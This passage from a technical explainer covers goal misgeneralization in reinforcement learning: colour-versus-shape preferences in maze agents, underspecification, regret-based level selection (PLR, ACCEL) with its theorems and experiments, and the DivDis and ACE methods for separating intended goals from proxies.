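*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) later reported a flaw in this test. The software shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before passing it to the agent. In a sample of 100 levels, this erased lines about half of the time and gems about 20% of the time, so the agent often had no visible red line to choose. The agent probably does prefer the gem, but less strongly than the test suggested. If the line was invisible in half of the tests and the agent took the gem in all of those,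 it must have taken the gem in about 78% of the others to reach 89% overall. But even visible objects were often only one to four pixels in size, which left little shape to detect.

### A thousand agents in a simpler maze

Ramanauskas and Şimşek rebuilt the experiment with mazes of 5 by 5 cells, no dead ends, and pure-coloured objects whose shapes remain visible after shrinking. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000. In most conditions they trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which determines the network's initial weights and the selection of training levels. Each agent then played the same 1,000 test levels for each pair of objects.

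Average episode length shows whether the agents could still navigate. A trained agent needs about 4 steps to reach an object, and an agent that moves at random needs about 96. Preference is measured by how often an agent reached one object before the other. As in CoinRun, an invisible object gave the baseline for accidental contact. An agent heading for a yellow line touched the invisible object first about 20% of the time, so reaching an object first 80% of the time counts as a full preference for it.

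With textured backgrounds, most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original maze. Several had no preference but navigated just as well. When a green line replaced the red one, many of the same agents went to the line, while others still chose the gem. With a blue line, some agents navigated much worse. A general preference for colour over shape would not explain why a green line attracted agents that had ignored a red one.

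### Detecting yellow through one colour channel

The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is full red and full green with no blue, so a yellow line on a black background appears in both the red and green channels, and a network can find it using either one alone. The table lists what an agent that relied on a single channel could detect in three tests.

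| Objects in the test | Relies on the red channel | Relies on the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Red line and yellow gem | both | gem only |
| Green line and yellow gem | gem only | both |
| Red line and green line | red line only | green line only |

An agent that relies on the green channel should choose the yellow gem over the red line, which it cannot detect. The gem and a green line are equally bright in that channel, but only the line has the shape from training, so the agent may choose the line over the gem. It would then seem to follow colour in one test and shape in the other, although it detects objects the same way in both.

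To test this explanation, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds. The results for red and green lines against the gem became much more alike. This suggests that the textures had caused the earlier difference, because their colours are spread unevenly over the three channels. When the agents chose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly. Many had no strong preference, presumably because they used both channels.

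In a regression across agents, preference for the green line over the red line accounted for 56% of the variation in preference for the yellow gem over the red line (R² = 0.56). Much of the apparent preference for colour over shape thus came from the channel an agent happened to use, and the reward did not favour one channel over another.

This explanation is incomplete. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so it had probably also learned something about shape. Another 100 agents learned to reach a red line on a black background, where only one channel contains the object. Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected no goal misgeneralization in this case, and they could not explain why the agents split about evenly when they had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem.

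### Whether colour or shape is the nuisance

A designer who wants the agent to find lines could recolour the object at random in the training images and keep the original actions. Colour would then be an unreliable guide, which would push the agent towards shape. A designer who wants yellow objects could redraw the line as a gem, a ring or a square, keep it yellow, and push the agent towards colour. Each would treat as a nuisance the feature that defines the other's goal, and, as with the coin and the door in the corridor, nothing in the training data would show which of them was right. (In the coloured jumping task, by contrast, the demonstrations showed that colour affected the correct action.)

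Neither edit fully identifies the goal. The training mazes contain only one object, so an agent could learn to approach anything that is not part of the maze. Recolouring would not rule this out, and an agent that learned this might treat red lines and yellow gems alike. Levels with a second object that earns no reward would help, but the designer would still have to decide which object earns the reward.

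In image classification, labels settle this kind of question by determining whether shape or texture gives the correct answer. In *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2020) generated pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a chimpanzee with the surface of a lemon. They trained one network to answer "chimpanzee" and another to answer "lemon", and described shape as a "nuisance factor" for the second. The network trained on shape labels did better on sketches (27.9% versus 24.3% correct), and the one trained on texture labels did better on photographs of materials (79.2% versus 73.3%).

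Ordinary augmentation can also shift a network's preference without changing the labels. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested a standard classifier on similar mixed pictures and counted the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. Distorting colours during training raised the proportion of these answers that matched the shape from 19.5% to 25.8%. Random cropping, which often cuts off part of an object's outline, lowered it from 28.4% to 19.5%. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that many of the test pictures do not show both features clearly, so these figures are rough.

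The useful features also differ between fields. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed one kind of feature at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. Networks for everyday photographs relied mainly on shape, those for medical images on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images more on texture. Scrambling colours by default might therefore remove the features a medical classifier needs most.

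### Inductive bias and random seed as tie-breakers

Training produces a single agent even when the training data fit several goals. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. If the procedure selects only on this performance, its choice among these models is arbitrary.

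Underspecification differs from cases in which the training data favour the wrong feature. For example, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they considered cancerous, and a network learned to use the marks. The marks may reflect information that the rest of the photograph lacks, so the most accurate model for those data has to use them, and retraining would produce the same flaw. In the yellow line maze, a policy that looks for lines earns as much reward as one that looks for yellow, so retraining may produce a different goal.

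When more than one goal fits the reward, inductive bias and the random seed together determine which one the agent learns. Inductive bias mostly determined the choice between a red line and a yellow gem on textured backgrounds, since most seeds gave the same result. It had much less influence on the choice between a red and a green line on black backgrounds, where different seeds gave different results.

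To study inductive bias, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on pictures in which colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the networks on pictures in which these features disagreed. Three very different kinds of network strongly preferred colour across ten random initializations. When they removed colour as a cue, the networks preferred size. They argue that rules based on simple features have short descriptions, and that far more settings of a network's weights produce simple rules than complicated ones, so training is more likely to arrive at a simple rule.

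But which rule is simple can depend on the network's details. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small language-model-style networks to recognize balanced brackets. In the training data, every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets was also properly nested. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar kinds of strings, but they applied different rules to strings such as ")(", which has equal numbers of each bracket but isn't properly nested. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, made networks with two layers more likely to check nesting and networks with one or three layers more likely to count brackets.

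Seeds can also produce rare exceptions. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background, where the line appears in all three colour channels, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another did worse than random movement when both lines appeared in only one channel. A search through so many results can be expected to find some unusual agents, but with 1,000 test levels per pair, a strong preference is very unlikely to be a measurement error. A developer who trained ten agents would have about a 2% chance of seeing a type that occurs once in 512.

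### Can a good inductive bias replace separating data?

One might argue that a designer who wants lines does not need levels that separate colour from shape, as long as the network has a strong enough bias towards shape. This can work. A network may learn the intended goal from ambiguous data, but its training score cannot confirm that it has. According to Bayes' rule,

P(intended goal | score) = P(score | intended goal) × P(intended goal) / P(score).

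If agents that pursue the line and agents that pursue yellow are equally likely to get a given score, then P(score | intended goal) equals P(score), and the two cancel in Bayes' rule. If half of all seeds lead to the intended goal, the probability that an agent with a perfect training score has that goal is still one half.

Small differences in score may not help either. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted the same speech-recognition model six times, changing only the random seed. On new recordings from the collection used in training, the six versions' error rates differed by only 0.04 percentage points. On a different collection they differed by 8.57 points, and the version that did best on the first collection did worst on the second.

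A designer who appeals to a network's known bias relies on data from another setting, because researchers find such biases by testing networks where the features disagree. The designer must also assume that the bias carries over, but in the simplified maze, changing the background was enough to alter the agents' preferences.

Data that separate colour from shape can be used in testing instead of training. D'Amour and colleagues recommend *stress tests*, which check for behaviour that ordinary test scores do not measure. A designer could train several agents on yellow lines, offer each a red line and a yellow gem, and keep one that reliably chooses the line. This would show which agents prefer lines in that test, but not what they would do when other features conflict.

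A network's internal activity may provide evidence even without such a test. In the bracket experiment, Li and colleagues found that some networks had a distinctive pattern of attention to the positions where nesting breaks down, even on ordinary strings. These networks were more likely to apply the nesting rule to the ambiguous strings. But the researchers needed the ambiguous strings to show that the pattern predicted the rule. The pattern also did not always cause the behaviour, since disabling one version of it made networks follow the nesting rule more often.

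### How earlier training affects the choice of goal

Brown and Young used mazes containing objects that each had one of three colours and one of four shapes. Twelve agents learned to reach one kind of object, and 96 others learned to reach one kind and then a second. Overall, shape influenced their later choices more than colour did, the opposite of the result in the yellow line maze. This may be because each object had a cell of 16 by 16 pixels, which made its shape much easier to detect than in the original maze.

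The balance also depended on the particular colour and shape. An agent trained to reach red crosses preferred crosses of other colours to red objects of other shapes, but an agent trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black, also the colour of the walls, had the least influence.

Earlier goals persisted through later training. An agent that learned to reach blue diamonds and then red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, that feature became more important and the new feature had less influence. An agent that learned to reach red diamonds and then red crosses valued red more than before, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did.

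Brown and Young model this by giving each colour and shape a value. An object's value is the sum of the two, and the agent is more likely to go to objects with higher values. Training on an object changes its colour and shape values until their sum reaches a target, and most of the increase goes to the feature that the network learns more easily. Assuming for simplicity that all values start at zero, their fitted parameters imply the following division of a red cross's value.

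| Training | Value from red | Value from cross |
|---|---|---|
| Red crosses only | 33% | 67% |
| Red diamonds, then red crosses | 75% | 25% |

After an agent trains on red diamonds, a red cross already has 42% of the target value because of its colour. This leaves less to learn, so the cross shape gains less value. The learning curves fit this account, as some agents' rewards did not drop when the goal changed to an object that shared a feature they already pursued.

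Even when Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one training stage, it correctly predicted many preferences of agents with two. However, a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well on the full data, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents. The study also used only one seed for each agent, so it cannot show how often retraining with another seed would have changed an agent's preferences, as retraining did in the simplified yellow line maze.

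## Mazes where the separating levels are rare

None of the training levels in the yellow line maze separated the candidate goals. A large simulated environment may contain some levels that do, but so few that they hardly affect training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied this situation in three maze games, where between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 training levels separated the goals. They compared ordinary training with methods that search for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible performance.

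### A formal definition of distinguishing levels

Given an environment, an intended goal and a proxy goal, a level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal in that level is also optimal for the intended goal. A level is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible return on the intended goal by more than C.

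The original corridor is non-distinguishing. Moving the coin to cell 2 makes it C-distinguishing for any C below 0.9, because the door policy then earns 0 instead of 0.9.

The definition treats the two goals differently, because a level is distinguishing only if training in it could penalize an agent for pursuing the proxy goal. Suppose there are coins at both ends of the corridor and the door is in cell 7. An agent that goes to the door still gets a coin in three steps, so the level is non-distinguishing, even though an agent that wanted coins could just as well go left.

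Suppose an agent should find some cheese in a maze, the proxy goal is to reach the top left-hand corner, and walls block that corner. No policy can reach the corner, so all policies are equally good for the proxy goal, including one that never touches the cheese. The definition requires only one such policy, so the maze counts as distinguishing, even though a particular agent looking for the corner might come across the cheese by accident.

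Abdel Sadek and colleagues analyse a setting in which a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the deployment levels are C-distinguishing. All other levels are non-distinguishing. Goal misgeneralization is most likely to arise when α is close to 0, and it does the most damage when β is close to 1.

### Theorem 1: a high average return permits the proxy goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and represent the imprecision of real training with a tolerance ε. Ordinary training may produce any policy whose average return over the fixed distribution of training levels is within ε of the best.

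Their first theorem states that if α ≤ ε, training may return a policy that, in deployment, pursues the proxy goal optimally and falls short on the intended goal by more than βC.

The proof constructs such a policy. It acts optimally for the proxy goal in every level, but in distinguishing levels it does so in a way that falls more than C short of the best return on the intended goal. This loss is zero in non-distinguishing levels, by definition, and at most 1 in distinguishing levels, because returns lie between 0 and 1. The policy's average loss in training is therefore at most α, which is within the tolerance. In deployment, it loses more than C per level in a share β of the levels.

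For example, let α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 0.9 and C = 0.8. The policy loses at most 0.01 in training, so it counts as near-optimal, but it loses more than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 in deployment.

The condition α ≤ ε is sufficient but not necessary. In the corridor with the coin moved in 2% of levels, the door policy lost 0.018, so it would also have met a tolerance of 0.019. The theorem does not determine how likely training is to produce such a policy, because it does not model inductive bias.

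### Theorem 2: low worst-case regret rules it out

The *regret* of a policy in a level is the best possible return there minus the return the policy gets. The *minimax regret* objective is to find the policy with the lowest worst-case regret. We can picture this as a game in which one player chooses a policy and an adversary responds with the distribution of levels that gives the policy the highest average regret.

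According to the second theorem, any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also comes within ε of the best possible return in deployment. The argument has three steps:

1. The deployment distribution is one of those the adversary could have chosen, so the policy's regret in deployment is no higher than its worst-case regret.
2. Its worst-case regret is at most ε above the minimum.
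3. The minimum is 0, because the policy can see the whole level, and a single policy can therefore act optimally in every one.

In the numerical example, the adversary would give the proxy-pursuing policy only distinguishing levels. The policy's regret would then exceed 0.8, far above the tolerance of 0.02. Any policy that passed the test would lose at most 0.02 in deployment, compared with more than 0.72 for the policy that ordinary training might return. This result does not depend on the share α, because the adversary can choose a level however rarely it occurs in training.

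Conversely, a policy is within ε of optimal for every distribution of levels only if it passes the minimax regret test. If an imperfect adversary finds levels whose regret is within δ of the worst, the bound weakens to ε + δ.

The third step fails when the agent cannot see the whole level. Suppose that in some levels the cheese is behind one of two identical doors, and opening either door ends the episode. Ignoring discounting, no policy can guarantee an expected regret below 0.5 in those levels. A policy can then ignore visible cheese in other levels, with a regret of 0.4, and still satisfy the minimax criterion, because its worst-case regret remains 0.5. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) describe how learning stagnates once the agent reaches the lowest achievable bound, because the adversary then presents only levels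 in which regret can't fall further. They propose a refined objective to address this. The problem doesn't arise in the three maze games, where the agent sees the entire maze.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried an adversary that looks for levels with a low return, and the agents failed even in ordinary mazes. In one of the games, about 80% of the levels the adversary collected had cheese the agent could not reach, compared with about 18% of newly generated levels with the cheese in the corner. Such levels have the lowest possible return, but the agent can learn nothing from them. Their regret is 0, so an adversary that maximizes regret avoids them.

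### Replaying and editing levels

Real training methods can only approximate the minimax regret game. The comparison included two methods that try to approximate it and one that does not. All three used PPO to update the policy.

*Domain randomization* draws new levels from the fixed training distribution before each update, so distinguishing levels make up a share α of the agent's experience throughout training.

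*Prioritized level replay* (PLR) keeps a buffer of levels and switches at random between two kinds of step. In one, it generates new levels, has the agent play them without learning, and stores those with the highest estimated regret in the buffer. In the other, it trains the agent on levels drawn from the buffer. The agent can therefore train many times on a distinguishing level that the generator produces only once.

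The experiments used a version of PLR from *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021), which trains the agent only on replayed levels. The original PLR also trained it on newly generated levels. Jiang and colleagues argued that this biases the policy towards doing well on random levels rather than in its worst case. They analysed equilibria, where neither the policy nor the selection of levels can improve by changing alone. If a share q of the training comes from random levels, the worst-case regret at equilibrium can exceed the minimum by up to 2q times the range of possible returns. With returns between 0 and 1 and 10% random levels, that is up to 0.2. Training only on replayed levels removes this excess, so the agent is more robust despite learning from less data. However, training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

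PLR can replay only levels the generator has already produced. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced *ACCEL*, which adds an editing step. After training on a batch of levels from the buffer, ACCEL makes small random changes to them, such as adding or removing a wall, and keeps the altered versions that have high regret. The method assumes that regret varies smoothly, so a slightly edited copy of a high-regret level probably has high regret too.

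The assumption that small edits change regret only slightly is plausible for walls. If an agent heads for the corner while the cheese lies elsewhere, adding a wall will rarely change where it goes. But a single edit that moves the cheese out of the corner can raise regret from 0 to almost the maximum. Smoothness therefore helps ACCEL generate more distinguishing levels only after it has found the first one.

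### Estimating regret

Calculating regret requires the best possible return in a level, which is usually unknown. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two solutions.

The *max-latest* estimate is the highest return the agent has ever achieved in the level minus its current average return there. It works in any environment and resembles Maximum Monte Carlo, which Jiang and colleagues proposed earlier.

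The *oracle-latest* estimate replaces the highest return so far with the true maximum. In a maze with one piece of cheese, calculating this maximum requires only the length of the shortest path. With a discount factor of 0.999, cheese 20 steps away gives a maximum of 0.999¹⁹ ≈ 0.981. In the game with keys and chests, the program checks 21,600 orders of collecting them. Few real tasks allow such a calculation, so these results indicate what a better estimate could achieve.

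If the agent has never found the cheese in a level, its highest and average returns there are both 0, so the max-latest estimate of regret is also 0, the same as for an unsolvable level. The estimate becomes useful only after the agent has reached the cheese by luck.

### Results in three maze games

The three games are simplified versions of games by Langosco and colleagues. Each level is a 13-by-13 grid in which a quarter of the cells, chosen at random, are walls.

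| Game | Rewarded | Proxy goal | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Share that domain randomization needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | reaching the cheese | go to the top left-hand corner | cheese in the corner | cheese anywhere | about 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | reaching the cheese | go to the dish | cheese on the dish | cheese and dish placed separately | about 1% |
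| Keys and Chests | opening chests | collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | about 10% |

The classification is approximate. The cheese is unreachable in some levels where it lies outside the corner, and in Keys and Chests, how much an agent loses by collecting unnecessary keys depends on where the keys are.

When trained with fewer distinguishing levels than the last column shows, domain randomization agents did badly on distinguishing levels at test time. They still did well in ordinary levels, and in the distinguishing ones they reached the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use. They therefore failed because of their goals, not a lack of capability. The required shares of distinguishing levels for Cheese in the Corner and for Keys and Chests are well above the 2% of levels with moved coins that made a large difference in CoinRun.

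The regret-based methods usually needed fewer distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them generalized correctly when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret was the most robust, generalizing correctly in all three games at every positive share tested, down to 1 in 100,000. PLR with the max-latest estimate was generally the least robust of the regret-based methods.

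The agents in the cheese games trained for 200 million steps, in batches of 256 parallel mazes with 128 steps each. If every maze in a batch was new, domain randomization generated about 1.6 million levels. At a share of 1%, about 16,000 of them were distinguishing levels, which was not enough in Cheese in the Corner. ACCEL generated about the same number of new levels, so at a share of 1 in 100,000, about 16 of them were distinguishing. It could succeed with so few because it kept them, edited them and trained on the copies. In domain randomization, each distinguishing level appeared once, in a batch made up almost entirely of levels where the proxy goal worked.

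Because of the extra search, training in the cheese games took about 80 minutes with the regret-based methods and 40 with domain randomization, so one could object that domain randomization should get more training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended domain randomization to 1.5 billion steps in Cheese on a Dish. At a share of 0.1%, the agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing, as one would expect if longer training lowers ε. At smaller shares, more training helped less and less, and most regret-based methods had already done better within 200 million steps.

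Inductive bias affected the results too. The agent receives each maze as a stack of grids, one for each kind of object. In Cheese on a Dish, the designers repeated the dish's position in six grids and gave the cheese only one, to make the dish easier to learn. When they used one grid for each, all the methods, including domain randomization, were fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were rare. Adding grids for the dish made domain randomization much more likely to fail, but made little difference to the regret-based methods. The share of distinguishing levels that a training method needs can therefore depend on how the maze is encoded, as well as on the task.

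For Cheese in the Corner, the researchers tested one trained agent from each configuration in a single maze with the cheese in 122 different positions. Agents reached the cheese in more positions with more advanced methods and with higher shares of separating levels, but even some of the better agents missed it in certain positions.

### When estimated regret misleads ACCEL

Keys and Chests was the exception. There, ACCEL with the max-latest estimate did worse than domain randomization and did not train on distinguishing levels more often than they occurred in the underlying distribution.

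The likely reason is that chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent rarely gets a high return there by chance. Suppose it usually opens one of the three chests in such a level and has never opened more. Ignoring discounting, the estimated regret is 1 − 1 = 0, although the true regret is 2. In an ordinary level, the agent may once have opened three chests and now open 2.5 on average, which gives an estimate of 0.5. ACCEL would then keep the ordinary level, fill the buffer with edited copies of it and discard the level that could have corrected the agent. ACCEL's greater flexibility makes the error worse, which may be why the same estimate harmed PLR less. With exact regret, ACCEL succeeded in this game as well.

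Researchers are still looking for better estimates. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the general problem that the search may favour tasks in which the agent does badly because of randomness, and may overlook informative ones. One remedy is to train a fresh policy on each level to find its best return. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an earlier method, FARR, does this, but that it takes a lot of computation where learning is slow. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) found that Maximum Monte Carlo worked poorly when a level generator directly maximized it. The paper proposes a score based on how far the agent's results fall below its critic's predictions over an episode.

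*PACE* (2026) instead scores a level by how much training on it changes the policy's parameters. This avoids estimating the best return, but the score may be low on the very levels where the agent's goal is wrong, because an agent that never finds the cheese in a level may also learn little from it.

### Training without any distinguishing levels

In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could add or remove walls and move the mouse's starting position, but could not move the cheese or dish or change the number of keys and chests. An edit therefore never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. With α = 0, the buffer contained no distinguishing levels, and the agents misgeneralized regardless of how regret was estimated.

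Abdel Sadek and colleagues then varied the edits. Each version made 12 changes to a level.

- **Original edits.** A copy of a distinguishing level stays distinguishing, so ACCEL can multiply the few it receives.
- **Edits that redraw the goal object's position from the training distribution.** The last change puts the cheese back in the corner with probability 1 − α. Most copies of a distinguishing level therefore become ordinary again, and this version did worse than the original.
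- **A random mixture.** About 35% of the edited levels keep their type and the rest are redrawn. The results fell between those of the first two versions.
- **Unrestricted edits.** The last change puts the cheese anywhere in the maze, or makes either keys or chests scarce with equal probability. This version filled the buffer with distinguishing levels and prevented goal misgeneralization even with α = 0, and it did so with both estimates of regret.

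The search succeeded at α = 0 because the unrestricted edits produced mazes with the cheese outside the corner, which the reward function then scored. The success is therefore not evidence that ordinary levels were enough to identify the intended goal. A designer can allow such edits without suspecting that the corner matters, but the edits must be able to move the cheese.

Regret-based methods can also succeed when the distinguishing levels have only limited variety. In another experiment, the cheese in these rare levels was always within a square region around the corner, but the agents were tested with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Domain randomization failed for every region size. The regret-based methods trained on the restricted levels more often, and in some cases their agents learned to find cheese throughout the maze.

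The second theorem has the same limits as the experiments. Its adversary chooses among the levels in a given space, and its guarantee covers only deployment levels in that space. If the simulator cannot place the cheese away from the corner, a policy that goes to the corner has zero regret in every level and therefore satisfies the minimax regret criterion.

The reward must also be correct in the levels that the search finds. The faulty sensor rewards the door whenever the coin is in cell 2, so in those levels the door policy has no regret and the coin policy loses 0.81. A regret-based method would prioritize those levels and train the agent to prefer the door. Under domain randomization, they would stay rare and might have little effect. The regret-based method amplifies rare errors in the reward along with rare evidence, and a designer is less likely to have checked the reward in unusual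 levels.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues are nevertheless optimistic about more capable systems. They argue that such systems should also make better adversaries, more able to detect or construct the rare situations in which an agent's goal is wrong. This argument is strongest for tasks with a rich simulator and a reward that a program can check, as in the mazes. It is weaker where people have to judge the outcome, because a better adversary may also find more situations in which people judge wrongly.

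### The monster gridworld: evidence that did not decide the goal

An experiment by Shah and colleagues shows that rare evidence can fail to correct an agent even when every episode comes from the same kind of level. The agent moves on a 14-by-14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters that chase it. Collecting an apple gives a reward of 1. Colliding with a monster gives a reward of -1, unless the agent carries a shield, in which case the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The best policy focuses on shields while monsters are present and on apples afterwards.

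Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200-step episodes. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so an agent trained on short episodes can do well whether it prefers shields all the time or only when there are monsters.

Yet the reward did distinguish between these goals. The agents trained on 25-step episodes ate some apples and received a reward for each, but they never received a reward for picking up a shield.

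In the longer test episodes, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters, which put them in an unfamiliar situation. Agents trained on 25-step episodes then kept collecting shields and ate fewer apples than those trained on 200-step episodes. They still ate some apples, so their behaviour lay between the intended goal and a constant preference for shields. The results are averages over eight agents for each training episode length, after at least 3 billion steps of training, when performance had stopped improving.

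The first theorem may explain why so much training did not help. A policy that prefers shields after the monsters have gone is still close to optimal if this situation hardly ever occurs, because the preference barely lowers the average return. Here the rare cases are moments within an episode instead of whole levels, but the effect on the average return is the same.

Training on 100-step episodes solved the problem. The resulting agents behaved almost identically to those trained on 200-step episodes, and once the monsters were gone they picked up shields only about as often as a random agent. The objects and rewards had not changed, but moments without monsters were now common enough to influence what the agents learned. ACCEL might have the same effect with short episodes if its edits could remove monsters from the starting grid, but Shah and colleagues did not test such a method.

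## Separating goals with unlabelled examples: DivDis and ACE

The regret-based methods could learn from a maze with the cheese outside the corner only because the reward function scored that maze. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced DivDis, a method that uses unlabelled examples on which the candidate features predict different labels. If such examples were enough by themselves, they would refute the claim that a designer needs labelled data to separate the intended goal from its proxies.

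### Training several heads to disagree

DivDis works with classifiers. In the photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand, the animal and the landscape predict the label equally well. Suppose the developer also has unlabelled photographs from the place where the classifier will be used, and some show cows on sand.

In the first stage, DivDis trains a network whose shared layers feed several output layers, or heads. Each head f_i gives its own answer ŷ_i. Training minimizes

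Σ L_xent(f_i) + λ₁ Σ L_MI(f_i, f_j) + λ₂ Σ L_reg(f_i),

where the middle sum runs over pairs of different heads.

- L_xent is the ordinary prediction error on the labelled photographs, so every head has to fit them.
- L_MI is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled photographs, KL[p(ŷ_i, ŷ_j) | p(ŷ_i) p(ŷ_j)]. It measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's.
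- L_reg penalizes a head whose overall mix of answers on the unlabelled photographs differs from an expected mix, usually that of the labelled data. Without it, a head could differ from the others by answering "cow" every time.
- λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the two penalties.

Suppose each of two heads predicts "cow" for half of the unlabelled photographs. Their mutual information is log 2 ≈ 0.69 whether they always agree or always disagree, because in both cases one head's prediction determines the other's. It is 0 if knowing one head's prediction does not help to predict the other's. Lee and colleagues aimed for independence instead of constant disagreement because a head that inverts another's predictions relies on the same features.

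In the second stage, DivDis ranks the unlabelled photographs by how strongly the heads disagree on them, a person labels the top few, and DivDis selects the head that classifies the most of these correctly. A single labelled photograph of a cow in the desert can be enough to make the choice.

### Birds on matching backgrounds

The Waterbirds dataset consists of pictures of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto photographs of water or land. Lee and colleagues removed every training image in which the bird and the background did not match, so that either feature predicted the label perfectly. The unlabelled images still included all four combinations of bird and background.

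Each accuracy below is for the combination that the classifier handled worst. Standard training scored 7.0%, far below chance, so the classifier had evidently learned the background. DivDis with two heads and 16 labels scored 82.4%. Training two networks independently and choosing between them in the same way scored only 36.0%, so the labels would have been of little use without the first stage.

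Standard training had no access to the unlabelled images or the 16 labels, so the comparison favours DivDis. In a fairer comparison, two other methods trained on labelled images from the target data. DivDis did better with 4 labels than either method did with 128.

### How many labels the choice needs

In another test, each image combined a handwritten digit with a vehicle. In training, zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks. One label was enough to identify the head that classified images by vehicle, if the heads' predictions differed on the labelled image. With randomly chosen images, 32 labels were enough.

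Lee and colleagues also prove that

m = 2(log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

randomly chosen labels suffice to pick the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ. Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the second best. For two heads, a 95% chance of success and a difference of 50 percentage points, m is 36. If the difference is only 10 points, m rises to 877. Choosing is therefore cheap when the first stage has produced heads that really differ.

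A person can even choose between the heads without target labels. Grad-CAM, which highlights the most influential regions of an image, showed that one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle, although both gave the same answer. Someone who knows that the labels refer to vehicles can then pick the right head from a single training image.

### ACE and the moved coin

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, named after the game, brought this approach to reinforcement learning. Their Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) is proprietary, so the paper shows what goes in and what comes out, but not how the algorithm arrives at its hypotheses. The procedure has five steps:

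1. The agent trains on ordinary levels, with the coin at the right-hand end, and collects examples of situations that did and did not earn reward.
2. It explores 50 levels in which the coin may be anywhere. It moves mainly to the right and saves the images from the first 50 time steps of each level, but receives no reward.
3. ACE compares these images with the earlier examples and produces two reward functions. R₀ rewards reaching the right-hand end and R₁ rewards getting the coin.
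4. A person looks at two images, one that R₀ scores highly and one that R₁ scores highly, and selects the one that shows success.
5. The agent trains for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using its own R₁ as the reward.

Armstrong and colleagues also tested a "prudent" agent, which skips the human choice and maximizes the average of R₀ and R₁. They estimated how many coins an agent collects without aiming for them by using a program that switches at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down-right.

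| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin (%) | Points above the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, always moves right | 55.50 | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13 | 3.63 |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42 | 9.92 |
| ACE agent with one human choice | 71.70 | 16.20 |

The paper describes the last result as a more than fourfold improvement, since 16.20 is over four times 3.63. This ratio probably overstates the improvement. The baseline does not dodge anything, so it presumably dies before reaching some coins. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the standard agent's small lead comes only from avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck. If so, the standard agent's 59.13% is the better estimate of what an agent collects without looking for coins, and ACE adds 12.57 points to that.

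Some of that could come from the extra practice on the new levels. The comparison can't rule this out, because none of the four agents practised there with R₀ as its reward. But practice in dodging would not explain why, on one recorded level, the ACE agent turned back for a coin it had passed, while the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

### Where the deciding information enters

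A developer who wanted to classify landscapes instead of animals could use the same photographs, and the first stage of DivDis would produce the same heads. The developer would just choose a different one. Unlabelled examples can therefore reveal that there are two candidates, but choosing the right one requires other information.

| Method | What separates the candidates | What chooses between them |
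|---|---|---|
| DivDis | unlabelled images in which the features conflict | labels for a few of those images |
| DivDis with Grad-CAM | the same images | a person who knows which region matters |
| ACE | images from 50 levels with moved coins | a person's choice between two images |
| Prudent ACE | the same images | a built-in rule |

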